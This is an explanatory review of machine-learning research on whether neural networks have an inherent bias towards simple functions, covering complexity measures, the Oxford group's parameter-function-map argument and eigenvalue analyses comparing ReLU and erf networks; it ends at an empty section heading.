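# Whether neural networks have an inherent simplicity bias, and how ReLUs, residual connections and layer normalisation change it

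## Random networks, the functions they compute and how complexity is measured

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights and biases. To train one, an engineer supplies examples with known answers and runs an algorithm, nearly always some form of gradient descent, that moves every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. Researchers judge the trained network by its generalisation, which is how well it does on examples that were not used in training. Many networks favour simple functions over complicated ones, a tendency called simplicity bias. Many researchers think this bias is a large part of why networks generalise, but they disagree about where it comes from.

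The ability of modern neural networks to generalise needs explaining because they usually have far more parameters than training examples. Countless parameter settings then fit the training data exactly, and most of the functions that fit are useless on new data. Classical learning theory predicts that such a model will overfit, memorising the accidents of its examples. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a small batch of examples, fitted the random labels perfectly with the same training settings, but error on new images was 90%, the same as guessing. Networks of the same kind generalise well when the labels are true, so a limited capacity to fit data cannot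 explain why they generalise. Explicit regularisation, meaning penalties and similar devices that constrain a model, cannot explain it either, because networks can generalise well without it. A decade later, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still starts from much the same problem, a learner that is not restricted to a simple class of models and generalises anyway.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, try to explain why deep neural networks generalise at all through the interplay of the architecture, the training algorithm and the structure of the data. They separate this from the practitioner's question of how to gain a few more points of accuracy from a network that already works. Any explanation must include the data because, by the no-free-lunch theorems, all learners do equally badly when averaged over every possible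 target. A preference for simple functions therefore helps only when the targets are themselves fairly simple. The dispute is mostly about how much of the rest is due to the architecture and how much to the algorithm.

### Networks with random weights

One way to isolate the architecture is to leave out training altogether: fill a network with random weights and see what function comes out. The usual subject is the multilayer perceptron, or fully connected network, the plainest architecture in use. Each hidden layer takes a list of numbers x and replaces it with

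φ(Wx + b),

where W is a table of weights, b a list of biases and φ the activation function, which acts on each number separately. Without φ, any stack of layers would collapse into a single linear map. The ReLU activation keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. GELU is a smooth relative of it, which multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below that input. The S-shaped tanh squeezes everything into the range from −1 to 1, and sine oscillates.

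A Boolean function of seven bits, for example, takes seven zeros or ones and returns a zero or a one. There are 2^7 = 128 possible inputs, so each function can be written as a list of 128 output bits, and there are 2^128 (about 3×10^38) such functions. An unbiased draw gives each one a probability of about 3×10^-39. If a learner is given the right answers for 64 of the inputs, 2^64 functions (about 2×10^19) fit those answers. A learner that chooses among them with equal probability will do no better than coin-flipping on the other 64 inputs.

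Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied this example with a ReLU network that has two hidden layers of 40 units, which comes to 2,001 weights and biases. They checked that it can express almost all of the 2^128 functions. The parameter-function map is the rule that takes a setting of all those weights and biases to the function the network then computes. Many settings lead to the same function, and some functions have vastly more settings behind them than others. Once one fixes a probability distribution over the parameters, the map turns it into a prior over functions:

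P(f) = the probability that a network with randomly drawn parameters computes f.

Researchers estimate P(f) by drawing parameters many times and counting how often each function appears. If every function were equally likely, the chance of any function appearing twice in 10^10 draws would be less than one in 10^18. In actual samples of that size, some functions appeared many times. These functions were simple, and the upper bound on P(f) fell exponentially as complexity rose. A sample of 10^10 cannot measure probabilities much below 10^-10, so any claim about the roughly 29 orders of magnitude between that limit and the average probability of a function relies on extrapolation.

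P(f) depends on both the architecture and the distribution from which the weights are drawn. The scale of that distribution is the weight magnitude. Mingard and colleagues draw weights from a Gaussian and write its standard deviation as σ_w. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) draw them from a uniform distribution whose width is a common default for initialising training, multiplied by an adjustable factor. In the Boolean example, the weight magnitude has little effect on P(f) with ReLU but a large effect with tanh, so a claim about "the architecture's bias" can be incomplete unless the weight magnitude is given.

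### Kolmogorov complexity and the number of complex functions

Saying that P(f) favours simple functions requires a definition of simple. The most general one is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints a given string. A very short program can print a list of 128 zeros, but printing a list without any pattern takes a program nearly as long as the list or longer.

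Complex strings vastly outnumber simple ones because there are far fewer short programs than long ones. There are only 2^K binary programs of length K, and each prints at most one string, so at most 2^K strings can have complexity K. Fewer than 2^118 programs are shorter than 118 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand of the 128-bit lists can be shortened by more than ten bits. Mingard and colleagues treat the number of functions with complexity K as growing roughly as 2^K up to the maximum. For an ideal compressor, half of all functions then have the maximum complexity, a quarter have one bit less, and so on.

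Because of this growth, a second quantity is needed alongside P(f). The complexity prior, P(K), is the probability that a random-weight network computes some function of complexity K, that is, P(f) summed over all functions of that complexity. P(K) can rise with K even while P(f) falls, so a network can strongly favour each simple function over each complex one and still produce complex functions nearly every time. Suppose that P(f) were proportional to 2^(−K/2). A particular function of complexity 20 would then be 2^40 times, or about a trillion times, as probable as a particular function of complexity 100. But there are about 2^80 times as many functions of complexity 100, so the network would still compute a function of complexity 100 about a trillion times as often as one of complexity 20. The two effects cancel and leave P(K) flat only if P(f) falls as fast as 2^(−K).

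### Working measures of complexity

No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so experiments use substitutes. For lists of bits the favourite is Lempel–Ziv (LZ) complexity, which comes from a compression method. The algorithm reads the list from left to right and cuts it into words, each the shortest stretch that has not occurred before; a repetitive list needs few words. Valle Pérez and colleagues use, for a list of n bits,

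K_LZ = log₂(n) × (words reading forwards + words reading backwards) / 2,

and set the value at log₂(n) for a list of all zeros or all ones. The factor log₂(n) puts the result on the scale of Kolmogorov complexity, so that a patternless list of 128 bits scores around 128 or more. The score depends on the order in which one lists the inputs, which is no property of the function itself, but in numerical order the effect is negligible.

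Two simpler measures apply to Boolean functions. The entropy of the outputs depends only on the fraction p of ones in the list:

S = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The entropy of a Boolean function's outputs, measured in bits, is zero if the function is constant and one if zeros and ones are equally common. Sensitivity is the fraction of single-bit input changes that change the output. A function of seven bits has 128 possible inputs, each with seven bits to flip, so its sensitivity is the number of flips that change the output divided by 896.

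The measures can disagree sharply, as three functions of seven inputs show when one works out the values by hand.

| Function | Entropy | Sensitivity | LZ complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Copy the last input | 1 | 0.14 | 21 |
| Parity: is the number of ones odd? | 1 | 1 | 91 |

Copying, parity and a random list with as many ones as zeros all have the same entropy. Parity has the highest possible sensitivity, although a one-line program computes it. Its LZ complexity is also well over halfway to that of a patternless list, because LZ detects only some kinds of regularity. Valle Pérez and colleagues tested whether entropy alone could explain their results by training networks only on targets with entropy 1. The error on unseen inputs still varied a good deal and rose with the target's LZ complexity, so LZ complexity captures something that matters for learning and that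 entropy misses.

Functions of continuous inputs call for something else. Teney and colleagues evaluate a network with two inputs on a grid of 64 by 64 points, which gives a picture of its function, and decompose that picture into waves. Write |c(k)| for the size of the component with frequency k. Fourier complexity is the average frequency weighted by size:

C_Fourier = Σ |c(k)| × k / Σ |c(k)|.

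For example, a spectrum might have a component of size 6 at frequency 1, one of size 3 at frequency 2 and one of size 1 at frequency 8. The sizes multiplied by their frequencies add up to 6 + 6 + 8 = 20, and the sizes alone add up to 10, so the Fourier complexity is 20/10 = 2. A single wave of frequency 2 also scores 2, even though it has no high-frequency component. Teney and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but found that the spectra of their random-weight networks always had a single peak, which an average summarises fairly. The formula also ignores the position and direction of the waves. In the paper's pictures, different activation functions produce visibly different textures that none of the scores captures.

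Their polynomial measure works the same way but uses Chebyshev polynomials instead of waves, and the order of each polynomial instead of frequency. A straight-line function scores low because it needs only the lowest orders. To measure LZ complexity on continuous outputs, they first round the values to ten levels. They rescale each measure to run from 0 to 1 because the measures have no common unit, and the scores correlate closely across their networks. Valle Pérez and colleagues also found that their Boolean measures correlate, though the measures differ in which regularities they detect.

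*Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out that any predictor corresponds to some way of measuring description length, and so has a simplicity bias by that measure. This objection is more basic than the choice of formula. The paper also questions whether a prior matched to LZ complexity is a useful stand-in for a universal preference for simplicity. None of this invalidates the measurements, but it does mean that "networks prefer simple functions" is meaningful only if the measure is specified. The interesting finding would be that the measure also suits the data people care about.

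### Very wide networks

For very wide networks, mathematics can replace much of the sampling. Each unit sums the outputs of the units in the layer below, each multiplied by its own random weight. When the sum has very many terms, the central limit theorem makes it Gaussian, and the sums for any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Before training, such a network is therefore a draw from a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions determined by the average output (here zero) and the kernel, which measures how strongly the outputs at any two inputs vary together. Neal proved this in 1996 for one hidden layer. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) and *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (Matthews, Rowland and colleagues, 2018) extended the result to deep networks, and *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian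 Processes* (Hanin, 2021) gave a new proof for a fixed depth with hidden widths that grow without limit. One computes the kernel layer by layer. The formula for a single step, called the correlation map, gives the similarity of two inputs' representations after a layer from their similarity before it. Applied many times, it may pull the representations of different inputs together (the ordered regime) or push those of similar inputs apart (the chaotic regime).

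The Gaussian process describes a network before training. The neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot and colleagues introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018), describes how the network learns. It measures how far a small gradient step on one training example shifts the output at another input. In a finite network the kernel changes during training, but in the limit of infinite width it stays fixed, and learning becomes a linear problem with an exact solution. The kernel has characteristic patterns (eigenfunctions), each with an eigenvalue that sets how fast gradient descent fits it. The slowest pattern limits the whole process, so the smallest eigenvalue sets the speed of convergence (*Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel in the Large Depth Limit*, 2019). The network generalises well when the patterns with large eigenvalues line up with the target. Mingard and colleagues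 accept that this theory is precise but object that it doesn't explain why those patterns so often match real data.

### Bias before, during and after training

Terms like "simplicity bias" are used for three different observations, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another. The first is the simplicity bias of networks with random weights, which is a property of P(f) or P(K) and involves no training data. The second is spectral bias, the tendency of networks in training to fit the low-frequency parts of a target function before the high-frequency parts. High frequency here means that labels change often between similar images, not that the images contain sharp edges. The third is the simplicity of the function that a network computes once training has stopped.

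A bias in a network's initial weights could plausibly persist through training, but this has to be shown. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-layer image network on CIFAR-10 from many different initial weight magnitudes. Under SGD with a low learning rate (a small step size) and batches of 128 images, test accuracy varied by 26.5 percentage points with the initial magnitude, although every version fitted the training set almost perfectly. Adam, a variant that adapts the step size for each weight, cut the spread to 4.3 points, and a well-tuned SGD recipe removed it. These figures measure accuracy rather than the complexity of the learned function, but they make it hard to assume that a bias in the initial weights will survive every training procedure.

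Another test, guess-and-check, replaces gradient descent with drawing random weights until a network fits the training data, so the result depends only on the architecture, the weight distribution and the data. If such networks generalise as well as those trained by SGD, this supports the volume hypothesis, which holds that among weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill most of the volume. Guessing is feasible only for tiny training sets. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) instead estimated the volumes statistically, for networks whose weights are all +1 or −1, and found that the advantage of gradient training generally shrank as the training set grew from 30 to 600 images. How much the architecture and the training algorithm each contribute to generalisation may therefore depend on scale.

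Researchers have drawn three conclusions from such evidence. Some argue that simplicity bias is built into the parameter-function map of neural networks, and that gradient descent mostly finds the functions that occupy the most volume in parameter space. In "Neural Redshift", Teney and colleagues propose that every architecture is biased towards some level of complexity, which is low only when components such as ReLUs, residual connections and layer normalisation make it low. Others argue that most of the simplicity comes from gradient descent, which favours particular solutions among the many that fit the training data.

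## The case that the bias is built into the mapping from weights to functions

The view that simplicity bias belongs to the parameter-function map comes mainly from a group at the University of Oxford that includes Guillermo Valle Pérez, Chico Camargo, Chris Mingard and Ard Louis. They argue that gradient descent, starting from a random point in parameter space, is far more likely to reach the huge region that produces a simple function than the tiny region that produces a complex one. Valle Pérez and colleagues accept that the training algorithm and various practical tricks matter, but estimate that these usually change accuracy by a few percentage points.

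### A bound from algorithmic information theory

Their general argument goes back to the coding theorem of algorithmic information theory, due to Solomonoff and Levin. Suppose a universal computer runs a program made of coin flips. Any particular program of K bits comes up with probability 2^(−K), so outputs that have a short program appear often. By the theorem, the probability of an output x is 2^(−K(x)), up to a constant factor. Nobody can calculate these probabilities in general, because some programs never halt. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived a usable relative of the theorem for ordinary maps, in which every input leads to an output. For a network, the input is a setting of the weights, the output is a function, and the bound is

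P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is an estimate of the function's Kolmogorov complexity, such as its LZ complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the map but not on f.

A coding argument explains why such a bound should hold. Suppose a network with random weights computes a function f with probability 1/1,000. Anyone who knows the architecture and the weight distribution can in principle work out the probability of every function and give the common ones short labels. A standard code gives f a label of about log₂(1,000), or ten bits. A program that contains this label and a description of the map can print f, so the complexity of f is at most about ten bits plus the length of that description. A function with a complexity of a hundred bits can therefore have a probability of 1/1,000 only if the description of the map takes at least about ninety bits.

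The map must therefore be simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that a network's map is simple because a short program can compute it. The program reads the list of parameters, fills in the architecture and evaluates the network on every input. Its length grows only with the logarithm of the number of input bits n, while a typical Boolean function takes 2^n bits to write down. The map must also be many-to-one, since otherwise the probabilities could not differ. In the seven-bit example, 2,001 floating-point numbers determine only 128 bits. Finally, the map must have many possible outputs, and it must be nonlinear, because linear maps show no bias. Networks clearly meet both of these conditions.

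The remaining condition is that the outputs should not be mostly pseudo-random, like the digits of π, which a short program can print but a compressor cannot shorten. Valle Pérez and colleagues call this the least understood condition. Their evidence for it is that they found no function with both high probability and high LZ complexity. This is a little circular, because the bound also predicts that there are no such functions.

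The bound limits the form a bias can take but doesn't prove that there is one, as Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge. A network that computed all 2^128 functions equally often would also satisfy the bound, because no list of 128 bits has a complexity much above 128. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Networks Are a priori Biased Towards Boolean Functions with Low Entropy*, add that the rigorous proof covers only true Kolmogorov complexity, and only when that complexity is large enough. They also point out that the bound depends mainly on the function and only weakly on the network, so it may miss differences between architectures.

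Some of that dependence enters through the slope, a. Mingard and colleagues estimate a roughly as the base-2 logarithm of the number of functions a network can produce, divided by the highest complexity among them. For the seven-bit ReLU network this gives a value near 1, about the rate needed to cancel the growth in the number of complex functions and keep P(K) flat. A perceptron, which has no hidden layers and outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs is positive, can produce only about 8.4 billion functions of seven bits, so the same estimate gives a slope roughly a quarter as large.

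An upper bound also allows simple functions to have low probability. No perceptron can compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, so XOR has zero probability there even though few functions are simpler. Dingle and colleagues found that the bound is tight for most inputs to a map. For a network, this would mean that a random weight setting usually gives a function whose probability is close to the bound, though many other simple functions may still lie far below it. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2020) links outputs far below the bound to unusually simple inputs. There are few such inputs, so these outputs have little total probability.

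The bound is still in use. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* (2025) lists deep neural networks, along with RNA and protein shapes, among the systems that show the bias, but it cites earlier work for this rather than testing it again. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* (2024) treats it as an open question which systems will show the bias.

### Sampling the seven-bit network

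Since the bound cannot establish that networks are biased, the Oxford case needs measurements. In their 2018 experiment with seven inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, Valle Pérez and colleagues drew 10^10 weight settings from one distribution and 10^7 from each of several others, Gaussian and uniform, with different variances. They ranked the functions by how often they appeared. The curves for the different distributions nearly coincided, and a formula with no adjustable constants fitted them well:

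P(r) = 1 / (r × ln 2^128) ≈ 1 / (89r),

where r is a function's rank. This is a form of Zipf's law, which also describes word frequencies. According to the formula, a sample of 10^10 reaches only about the hundred million most common functions out of 3×10^38. Extended to the last rank, it implies that P(f) ranges over 39 orders of magnitude and that only about one function in 89 has an above-average probability.

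Mingard and colleagues made a similar extrapolation for a perceptron, where the true number of functions is known. A power law fitted to the common functions implied that a seven-input perceptron can produce 7.63 billion functions, 91% of the true number. This makes the method more credible, though the exponent was −0.85 instead of −1. The rarest functions also deviated from the power law with five inputs, where they could find every function.

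To compare the probability of functions with their complexity, Valle Pérez and colleagues used 10^8 draws. They left out functions that appeared only once, because the true probability of these might be much lower than 10^-8. The high-probability functions were simple by LZ complexity, by the size of the smallest Boolean expression and by sensitivity to changed inputs. Increasing the depth from no hidden layers to two increased the number of complex functions, most likely because the network could express more. With five and eight layers, the distribution shifted back towards lower complexity.

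They also tested a four-layer convolutional network, which is closer to the networks used in practice and applies the same small filters across a whole image. They gave it 250 random weight settings and recorded how each labelled 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Counting repeats is impossible at this size, so they estimated each labelling's probability with the Gaussian process approximation. Labellings with a higher estimated probability were simpler, in the sense that fewer images had a close neighbour with a different label.

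### From the prior to generalisation

To connect the prior with generalisation, Valle Pérez and colleagues use a PAC-Bayes theorem, a type of guarantee about average error. Write P(U) for the probability that a random-weight network happens to label all m training examples correctly. If the learner picks among the functions that fit in proportion to P(f), then with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of examples its expected error ε satisfies

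−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1).

For 10,000 examples with two possible labels and δ = 0.05, an unbiased prior gives P(U) = 2^(−10,000), or about 10^(−3010), and the upper bound on the error is 50%, no better than guessing. If the prior favours the true labels enough to raise P(U) to 10^(−434), the bound drops below 10%. Random weights would still essentially never fit the data, but the prior would be good enough for learning.

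On 10,000 images sorted into two groups, the convolutional network had an error of 2.3% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, against a bound of 13.4%. For CIFAR-10 the error was 32.0% and the bound was 48.5%, which is barely better than guessing. The bounds still rose and fell with the true errors across datasets and as the experimenters randomised more of the labels.

The theorem applies only if training picks functions roughly in proportion to P(f), and the 2018 evidence for this was mixed. In the seven-bit problem, two training methods found individual functions about as often as the Gaussian process predicted when its weight magnitude was 10, but the match was much worse when the magnitude was 1. Valle Pérez and colleagues also measured the weights of networks after training and found a variance about ten times smaller than they had assumed. With the measured values, the bounds rose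 above 50%. They concede that SGD may itself bias training towards better solutions.

### A proof for the perceptron

For the very smallest networks, Mingard and colleagues proved in 2019 that a bias exists, without any appeal to algorithmic information theory. Their perceptron has n binary inputs and no bias term, the constant that a unit normally adds to its weighted sum. It outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ > 0 and 0 otherwise. Let t be the number of inputs, out of 2^n, for which the output is 1. If the weight distribution is symmetric, so that reversing the sign of any weight leaves the probability unchanged, then

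P(t) = 2^(−n) for every t from 0 to 2^n − 1.

The count cannot reach 2^n because the all-zero input always gives 0.

With n = 2 one can check this by hand. Suppose that the two weights have sizes 2 and 1. There are four equally likely combinations of signs:

| Weights | Output for 10 | Output for 01 | Output for 11 | Count t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2, +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| +2, −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
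| −2, +1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −2, −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each count appears once, so each has probability 1/4. If the second weight is larger, the two middle rows swap counts and the probabilities stay the same. The general proof works the same way. For any fixed sizes, the 2^n combinations of signs give 2^n different counts.

The number of ones is distributed very differently for functions picked at random. If a fair coin decides the output for each of the four inputs, the probabilities of getting 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 ones are 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16. With seven input bits there are 128 possible inputs, and the number of ones clusters tightly around 64. The chance of ten or fewer ones is then below one in 10^24, compared with 11/128, or about 9%, for the perceptron.

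The theorem gives every count the same probability, but far more functions have some counts than others. Only one function has t = 0, so it gets the full 2^(−n). With five inputs, Mingard and colleagues found 370 perceptron functions with t = 16, so on average each of those is 370 times less likely than the constant function. Adding a random bias term of any substantial size strengthens this effect, because a large constant puts every input on the same side of the threshold. As the term's scale grows, the probability of each of the two constant functions approaches one half.

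Nonlinear hidden layers also strengthen the preference, while purely linear layers leave P(t) unchanged. Mingard and colleagues proved that, in infinitely wide networks, adding a ReLU layer never raises the average entropy of the outputs for any set of inputs, and lowers it unless all the inputs are already perfectly correlated. The proof covers networks with no bias terms or sufficiently large ones. If the bias terms are small, it holds only beyond a certain depth.

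A ReLU layer makes the representations of different inputs more alike. If two inputs have correlation 0, their representations after the layer have correlation 1/π (about 0.32), which raises the chance that the network gives them the same label from 50% to 60%. As depth grows without limit, the probability that the network computes one of the two constant functions approaches 1. That prior would be useless for learning any other function.

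Mingard and colleagues report one exception, a perceptron without a bias term whose inputs are coded as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1. It always gives opposite inputs opposite labels, so exactly half of its outputs are ones and the entropy is always at its maximum. Adding ReLU layers or a bias term restores the preference for low entropy, and they regard the exception as an accident of symmetry. Still, even this simple result depends on how the data is coded.

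### Low entropy and low complexity

The theorem concerns entropy, which is only loosely related to complexity. A function with few ones has to be fairly simple, because a formula can list the inputs that produce them. Mingard and colleagues show that for a function with n inputs and t ones, n × min(t, 2^n − t) − 1 ANDs and ORs are always enough, which is 20 for seven inputs and three ones. But a function with as many ones as zeros may be complex, or it may be very simple, such as one that copies its last input.

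The perceptron theorem establishes a preference for lopsided functions, which give nearly every input the same label, and some simplicity follows from that. This is weaker support for the Oxford view than it may appear, since standard datasets usually have classes of similar size and the preference does little to help networks learn them. Mingard and colleagues themselves suggest that it may be a drawback. They cite evidence that batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values across a batch of examples, makes ReLU networks less likely to compute a constant function, and they think this may partly explain why the technique improves generalisation.

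Sampling also shows a preference for simplicity among functions with the same number of ones. Among perceptron functions of seven inputs with t = 64, the seven most common were those that copy one of the inputs. Each function corresponds to a set of inequalities between the weights. Mingard and colleagues conjecture that complex functions are less common because they typically need more complicated inequalities, which would leave them a smaller region of parameter space.

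The strength of this extra preference depends on the weight distribution, even though P(t) does not. With five inputs, the function that copies one particular input is about three times as likely as the average function with t = 16 if the weights are uniform, and about ten times as likely if they are Gaussian.

### Robustness to flipped bits

Simplicity can also be defined by how many bits of an input one must flip before the network changes its classification. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd studied this number in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2019). Mingard and colleagues summarise the result as a bias of infinitely wide networks towards functions that are robust to changes in the input.

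For a perceptron with Gaussian weights, no bias term and n inputs coded as −1 or 1, flipping k inputs gives a new input vector whose correlation with the old one is 1 − 2k/n. The chance that the two vectors get different labels is arccos(1 − 2k/n)/π. With 100 inputs, a single flip changes the label about 6% of the time. With 1,000 inputs, it takes ten flips to reach the same 6%, because only the fraction of inputs flipped matters. For a function picked at random, the chance is 50% after a single flip, however many inputs there are.

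Hidden ReLU layers make the classification even more stable. When half of the bits flip, the perceptron's output changes 50% of the time, compared with about 40% for a very wide network with one ReLU layer.

This kind of robustness differs from low entropy. The perceptron in this example always labels exactly half of its inputs 1, yet small changes to an input seldom change its output. The example is therefore evidence for the Oxford view in a case where the entropy theorem provides little. But smoothness is only a rough guide to Kolmogorov complexity, as Mingard and colleagues note and the example of parity shows.

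### Random construction in general

Berchenko (2024), in *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning*, goes further and calls the bias universal among models with many more parameters than examples. Berchenko argues that people build functions out of parts rather than drawing them from a list of equally likely functions. Even if they choose every part uniformly at random, the resulting functions are not uniformly distributed.

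Berchenko's main example has no neural network in it. It uses Boolean formulas in the form of random trees, in which each internal node is AND or OR with equal probability and each leaf is one of the n variables or its negation. The learner is guess-and-check: build random trees until one fits all s training examples. Let L be the number of internal nodes in the smallest tree that computes the target. A large random tree computes the target with probability at least

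(1/4) × (1/(8n))^L,

so the search needs at most 4 × (8n)^L attempts on average. A bad function, which agrees with the target on no more than a fraction q of all inputs, passes all s examples with probability at most q^s. The chance that the search ends with a bad function is therefore at most 4 × (8n)^L × q^s, which becomes negligible once s is large enough compared with L × ln(8n).

For black-and-white images of 784 pixels and a million examples, this formula guarantees at least 90% agreement for targets of up to about 12,000 nodes. Berchenko's own figure is of the order of 350,000, but it is a looser estimate that leaves out constants. The search would take far too long to be practical, but it uses no optimiser, so an optimiser cannot explain why it generalises. The example also guarantees a minimum probability for a simple function, whereas the bound of Dingle and colleagues only limits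 how probable a complex function can be.

Berchenko's results for neural networks are narrower. A very wide network trained by gradient descent and one found by guess-and-check both behave as Gaussian processes fitted to the training examples, and Berchenko concludes that gradient training is not what makes them generalise. However, the two processes generally have different kernels, the NTK for the trained network and the kernel of the random-weight network for the other, so their predictions may differ.

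In narrow, deep networks Berchenko identifies a different mechanism. If all the units in a ReLU layer happen to output zero and there are no bias terms, every later layer outputs zero as well, so a deep enough network computes a constant. With 40 units per layer the chance of this at any one layer is 2^(−40), and it would typically take about a trillion layers. For activation functions such as tanh, Berchenko proves that repeated layers shrink small inputs towards zero if the standard deviation of the weights is below

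1 / (√w × the slope of the activation function at zero),

where w is the width. Larger weights fall outside the theorem, so in deep networks the supposedly universal bias has a proof only for some weight magnitudes.

A final theorem covers deep networks fitted to data by guess-and-check. Such a network probably gives a new input the label of one of the training examples, and is more likely to use the label of an example that is more similar to the input. The proof requires fewer examples than input dimensions, examples at right angles to one another, and early layers that act linearly. These conditions are far from ordinary practice. Berchenko does not analyse SGD, but conjectures that it finds similar solutions.

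### Weight scales and components left out

Most of this evidence comes from plain ReLU networks. Without bias terms, multiplying all the weights of a ReLU network by the same positive number rescales the output without changing its sign, so the classification stays the same. This partly explains why P(f) barely depends on the weight magnitude. When Yang and Salman repeated the experiment in 2019 with large weights and an S-shaped activation function similar to tanh, the simplicity bias disappeared as they added layers. Mingard and colleagues accepted this result, attributed it to the chaotic regime and predicted that ReLU networks would most likely not show it.

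The early experiments also could not show that the bias was what made networks generalise. Mingard, Rees and colleagues name this as the weakness of the earlier work, including their own group's, in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), the preprint of their 2025 paper. Researchers could not significantly change the strength of the bias, so some other property of the networks might have explained their good performance. The 2018 and 2019 experiments used only fully connected and convolutional networks, without residual connections, layer normalisation or attention.

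## The case that the bias depends on the network's components

The Oxford group measured the bias almost entirely in ReLU networks, although the conditions behind their general argument also hold for networks with other activation functions. Yang and Salman (2019) concluded in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* that not every architecture has the bias. Teney and colleagues later argued this more broadly in *Neural Redshift*.

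### The Boolean experiment with a different activation function

Yang and Salman kept the seven-input architecture of Valle Pérez and colleagues but coded the inputs as −1 and 1. They compared ReLU with erf, an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1 like tanh. For each setting, they drew 10^4 networks with Gaussian weights of variance σ_w²/n, where n is the number of inputs to the layer.

With ReLU, a single function made up more than 10% of the sample. With erf, repeats became rarer as σ_w² grew, and at σ_w² = 4 no function appeared twice.

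A sample of this size is a weak test for bias. Ten thousand networks form about 50 million pairs, so the absence of repeats shows only that the chance of two networks computing the same function is probably below about one in ten million. For an unbiased draw, that chance would be about 3×10^-39, so the networks could be considerably biased and still produce no repeats.

### Reading the bias from eigenvalues

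The stronger argument uses the theory of very wide networks, in which a random-weight network is a draw from a Gaussian process. Any function of inputs coded as −1 and 1 is a sum of products of those inputs, and there is only one way to write it. The majority vote of three inputs, for example, is

½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃).

The number of inputs in a product is its degree, which corresponds to frequency. A product of degree 0 is a constant, a product of degree 1 is a single input, and the product of all seven inputs is parity. Yang and Salman treat low degree as simple but concede that this measure is imperfect.

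They proved that these products are the eigenfunctions of the kernel of any multilayer perceptron, and that the eigenvalue μ_k depends only on the degree k. A very wide random-weight network therefore computes

f(x) = Σ √μ_k × ω × (product of k inputs),

where the sum runs over all 128 products and each has its own independent standard normal number ω. The Boolean output is the sign of f(x). Eight eigenvalues, μ₀ to μ₇, thus determine the whole prior over functions. Since there are C(7,k) products of degree k, that degree's share of the variance is C(7,k) × μ_k divided by the total over all degrees.

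For the ReLU network with σ_w² = 2 and bias variance σ_b² = 2, the constant term accounts for more than 80% of the variance. A typical f is therefore a constant plus small corrections, and it has the same sign for nearly every input, which is why one function appears so often.

The erf network in this comparison has no bias terms, and erf is an odd function, so flipping the sign of every input flips the sign of the output. This removes all the even degrees, including the constant. Most of the variance goes to the seven linear functions, about 77% according to Yang and Salman's formulas for two hidden layers with σ_w² = 4. The network still strongly favours simple functions, even though none of them appeared twice in the sample. Repeats are rare because mixing the seven linear functions in different proportions produces millions of different Boolean functions.

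Depth removes the remaining preference for simple functions. In a 32-layer erf network with σ_w² = 4, all the odd-degree eigenvalues are equal, so the seven linear functions have only their proportional share of the variance, 7/64 or 11%. This happens because the network is in the chaotic regime. Two inputs that differ in one bit start with a correlation of 5/7, which falls below 0.01 after 32 layers, by the formula for erf. The labels of different inputs become independent and equally likely to take either value, except that opposite inputs must get opposite labels. The network therefore computes each of the 2^64 odd functions with the same probability.

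This result concerns the limit of infinite width, but it does not depend on the symmetry. Yang and Salman repeated the test with inputs coded as 0 and 1, as in the original experiment. They expected somewhat more simplicity bias, because this coding acts like adding a bias term and shrinking the first layer's weights. ReLU networks again heavily favoured a few functions. With erf, the preference again weakened as σ_w² rose, and the 32-layer network showed no bias. Mingard, Rees and colleagues have since reported a similar contrast between ReLU and tanh.

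### From eigenvalues to learning

Yang and Salman also tested whether these eigenvalues predict what a network learns. They computed kernels for functions of 128 inputs at depths from 1 to 128, then trained ReLU networks on target polynomials of known degree. Loss on held-out data was generally lower when the target's degree had a larger share of the variance, but the relationship was loose. The best depth rose with the target's degree, and adding layers beyond that depth made the results worse. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks with about five hidden layers did best when gradient descent trained every layer.

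The NTK, which describes training all the layers, usually gives high-degree components a larger share of the variance than the kernel of the random-weight network does. In this theory, then, gradient descent on the whole network favours simple functions less strongly than the random-weight prior does. In the accompanying experiments, training the last layer alone was meaningfully better than training all the layers only when the target was a constant.

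### The Neural Redshift experiments

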